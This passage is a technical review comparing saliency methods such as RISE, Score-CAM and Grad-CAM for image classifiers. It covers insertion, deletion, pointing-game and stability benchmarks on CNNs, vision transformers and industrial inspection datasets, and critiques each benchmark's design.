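| Poppi and colleagues | 0.196 | 0.470 | 26.1% |
| Naidu and colleagues (IS-CAM) | – | 0.482 | 66.0% |
| Wang, Naidu and colleagues (SS-CAM) | – | – | 90.1% |

The main known difference between the two insertion tests is that Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred picture, while Wang and colleagues started from a single uniform colour. They also used different samples of photographs. The Average Drop tests differ in whether half the picture is blanked, and they may also differ in which version of Score-CAM's weights they use.

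Insertion and deletion scores can be compared safely only within one paper. Wang and colleagues and Poppi and colleagues both found that Score-CAM had better insertion and deletion scores than Grad-CAM on VGG16, but its advantage in insertion was 0.029 in the first paper and 0.274 in the second.

### A test with regions that cannot matter

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested RISE and Score-CAM together with nine other methods. They avoided human boxes by building pictures in which they knew that some regions could not affect the output. Their test, DiFull, works as follows:

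1. Choose photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, and arrange four of them in a 2 by 2 grid.
2. Put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners.
3. Pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately, so that no filter reads from two photographs at once.
4. Give each photograph its own copy of the final classifier.
5. Make a map for one photograph's class, and measure what share of the positive importance falls on that photograph.

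A perfect map scores 1, and a map with equal values everywhere scores 0.25. Any importance outside the correct photograph is certainly wrong, because nothing there can affect the output. In an ordinary grid test, the other photographs can affect it. In one example from Rao and colleagues, two breeds of dog shared so many features that each raised the other's score, and occlusion correctly marked both.

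The repeated class is a hard case for Score-CAM because the method gives each channel a single weight and applies it across the whole picture. A channel that responds to dogs' faces is active in both corners, so any weight it gets because of the top left dog also highlights the bottom right one. Grad-CAM has the same weakness. RISE should do better, since hiding the second dog doesn't change the score and its pixels stay at the baseline value.

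The floor would still lower RISE's measured score, as it does in the energy-based pointing game, even if the map contained no error. Rao and colleagues also used only 1,000 masks for RISE, which doubles the random error compared with the 4,000 masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used for VGG16.

Analysts usually apply RISE to the input image and Score-CAM to the last convolutional layer. Rao and colleagues argue that explaining only the last part of a network is easier, and that late activations locate objects better in any case. They therefore tested every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet18, making 2,000 maps per method in each kind of test. The differences between some of the methods practically disappeared when they were applied at the same layer.

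Score-CAM's advantage over RISE in locating objects may not come from better weights. When Rao and colleagues applied RISE to the last layer, masking its activations at random, RISE started from the same coarse, object-shaped maps as Score-CAM. But the argument about difficulty fits Grad-CAM better than the original Score-CAM, because Score-CAM's masked images pass through the whole network.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

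Most of these tests used CNNs from 2014 to 2016. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, seven of which use some form of attention, using the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with an exact outline of each object. The methods included RISE, LIME, occlusion and Grad-CAM, but not Score-CAM.

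The table gives the pointing-game results and Max-Sensitivity, which is the largest change in a map across three slightly altered copies of the photograph. Lower values are better because they mean the map is more stable.

| Network | Pointing game: RISE | Pointing game: occlusion | Pointing game: Grad-CAM | Sensitivity: RISE | Sensitivity: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
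| ViT-B/16 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 1.94 |
| Swin-B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.70 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| MobileViT | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 1.19 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 1.70 |

RISE was poor at locating objects. A random point falls inside the box around the object about 61% of the time, so its score of 0.68 on Swin-B and PVT-v2 is only a little better than chance. It did worse than occlusion on seven of the eight networks and tied for last place on ResNet-50. In the original paper, however, RISE came close to the best methods on a different ResNet-50.

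The number of masks may be part of the reason. Nishankar and colleagues don't state how many they used, but their running times suggest far fewer than 8,000. RISE took an average of 0.67 seconds per photograph, which would be only 0.08 milliseconds per run with 8,000 masks. Occlusion took 11 seconds, although with the settings of Petsiuk and colleagues it needs about one eighteenth as many runs as RISE. Fewer masks make a noisier map, and a noisy map can easily have its highest point in the wrong place even if most of the map is right.

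Grad-CAM's near-perfect results also call for caution, because the boxes are large and central. When Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of each map inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from 1.00 to 0.51, while a random map scored 0.18. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. The researchers did not test RISE or the other masking methods this way because of the computation required.

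On the two EfficientViT networks, RISE located objects better than Grad-CAM, which fell below chance on the larger one. These networks use a form of attention that needs less computation and spreads information across the picture. Nishankar and colleagues found that activity in the last layer was much flatter in these networks than in Swin-B, so any sum of that layer's activation maps would be a poor guide to where an object is. Score-CAM sums the same kind of map, so it would probably locate objects poorly too, whatever weights its masked runs produced.

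RISE did best on stability, with the best average rank of the 11 methods that work on every network. Grad-CAM was more stable on five of the eight networks, but RISE never had a very bad score. Grad-CAM's score of 1.94 on ViT-B/16 may partly reflect the software, since Nishankar and colleagues got 0.27 when they repeated the test on 100 photographs with their own simpler version. A stable map isn't necessarily faithful. Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention values of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes, was the most stable on ViT-B/16, but its highest point was inside the box only 64% of the time.

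### Diffuse maps and an uninformative correlation

Nishankar and colleagues describe RISE's maps as highly diffuse. They measured this with a sparseness score similar to the Gini coefficient of income inequality. The score is 0 when every pixel has the same value and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the total value. RISE scored between 0.02 and 0.04, while LIME scored between 0.76 and 0.90.

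The floor of a RISE map, its lowest value, also affects the map's Gini coefficient. In the four-cell example, the RISE values are 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which have a coefficient of 0.11. Subtracting the lowest value from all four gives 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which have a coefficient of 0.45, even though the ranking of the cells and the differences between them stay the same.

Nishankar and colleagues say they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before measuring it, which should have removed most of the floor. The scores make this doubtful. If a map's values were spread evenly between its lowest and highest, a coefficient of 0.034 (the ResNet-50 result) would mean that the highest value was only about 20% above the lowest. A smooth map that ran from 0 to 1 would normally score several times as much. If the floor remained, it could also have made RISE look more stable, because the same change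 is proportionally smaller when a map's values are large everywhere.

The benchmark's main test of faithfulness did not distinguish between the methods. Each trial changes 224 random pixels in a photograph and records both the change in the output and the total importance the map gave those pixels. After 20 trials per photograph, the test calculates the correlation between the two. The average correlation for every method and network was between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no evidence that any method was better than another ($p = 0.57$).

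The design makes this unsurprising. The 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the picture, so changing them hardly affects the output. If importance and effect were completely unrelated, correlations from 20 trials would still vary from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{20-1}} \approx 0.23$$

Nishankar and colleagues observed standard deviations of roughly 0.22 to 0.25, about what chance alone would produce. Averaging over 1,000 independent photographs should reduce the error in each average to about 0.007, so some of the averages are too large to be explained by chance. But a method with a positive average on one network often has a negative average on another. RISE's average, for example, ranged from −0.041 on Swin-B to 0.020 on PVT-v2.

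A second faithfulness measure, which removes 448 pixels at each step, was somewhat more informative. RISE had the highest score on ViT-B/16, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1. The overall differences between methods were not quite statistically significant after correction for testing five measures ($p = 0.055$), and Nishankar and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive.

Newer methods have restrictions too. AttnLRP, from 2024, traces importance backwards through a transformer, using special rules for the attention layers. On ViT-B/16, the highest point of its map was inside the box 83% of the time, compared with 73% for RISE, and it took 0.06 seconds per photograph. Its maps were less stable, with a sensitivity of 0.93. Its rules cover only the standard form of attention, so Nishankar and colleagues could not use it on the other seven networks. Ra-NEM, the trained explanation network, needs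 the classifier's activations and its own training stage.

Results on one network only weakly predict results on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing-game score on each network and found an average rank correlation of 0.35 between networks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. RISE's and Score-CAM's original results on VGG16 and ResNet50 are therefore weak evidence of how the methods would compare on recent transformers.

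### Wafers and defective products

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) shows that RISE's performance also depends on the images. It compares RISE with a standard method on each of four networks: Attention Rollout for ViT-Tiny, and Grad-CAM for Swin-Tiny, DenseNet121 and a ResNet18 with added attention modules. RISE used 4,000 masks per map in both of the study's tasks.

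The first task is to recognise nine patterns in wafer maps, which are pictures, 64 pixels wide, of the working and failed chips on a disc of silicon. In the second, the networks label photographs of products such as carpets and metal nuts, from the MVTec AD collection, as good or defective. The study tested 198 wafer maps and 200 photographs of defective products.

| Network and rival method | Wafer deletion: rival | Wafer deletion: RISE | Product deletion: rival | Product deletion: RISE | Product insertion: rival | Product insertion: RISE |
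|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

On the wafer maps, RISE had by far the best insertion scores, from 0.818 to 0.858, compared with 0.480 to 0.689 for the other methods. Grad-CAM on the two CNNs did no better than removing pixels in random order, which scored 0.498 on ResNet18 and 0.508 on DenseNet121. Grad-CAM's maps for ResNet18 showed much the same blob in the same corner for every wafer, so it was an unusually weak comparison for RISE.

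The deletion test suited RISE because both replace pixels with zeros. Zero is a sensible choice here because it encodes the background outside the wafer. But when the study used a blur instead, the ranking of the standard methods changed. Attention Rollout rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on ResNet18, at 0.559, became the best of the four. The study did not run the blur test on RISE, so RISE's large lead was shown only for removal with zeros.

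On the product photographs, RISE had much worse deletion scores than Grad-CAM on ResNet18, Swin-Tiny and DenseNet121, but better insertion scores on ResNet18 and Swin-Tiny. On ViT-Tiny, RISE was better on deletion and worse on insertion. The two measures agreed only on DenseNet121, where both favoured Grad-CAM, though the insertion scores differed by just 0.007. These results come from one trained copy of each network, so another copy might rank the methods differently.

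To test whether RISE's grid was too coarse for small defects, the study tried 16 and 32 cells per side instead of 8 on 50 photographs. Finer grids gave no consistent improvement. On ViT-Tiny, the deletion score rose from 0.656 with 8 cells to 0.989 with 16 and 0.914 with 32. But a finer grid needs many more masks, and the study did not test larger numbers of them. The resulting noise could have cancelled any benefit of smaller cells, so the coarse grid may still be part of the problem.

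Another possible explanation for the high scores is that DenseNet121's output hardly depended on how much of the photograph was visible. With RISE's ranking, the average probability of its original label was 0.94 both as pixels were removed from the photograph and as they were restored to a blank picture. The network may treat a blank patch as damage. Covering a real defect would then replace one defect with another, and even a correct map would get a bad deletion score.

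Comparing the maps with the outlines of the defects gives some support for this. On the three networks tested with Grad-CAM, the brighter half of the RISE map had an overlap of 0.16 to 0.21 with the real defect, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for the brighter half of the Grad-CAM map. RISE was therefore better at finding the defect on the same networks where its deletion scores were worse. The study suggests another cause, which is that networks pretrained on ImageNet carry over different features and respond differently to masking. Hiding random patches in photographs of good products would help decide between the two explanations. If the networks then labelled those products defective, the deletion scores would reflect the effect of the patches more than the quality of the maps.
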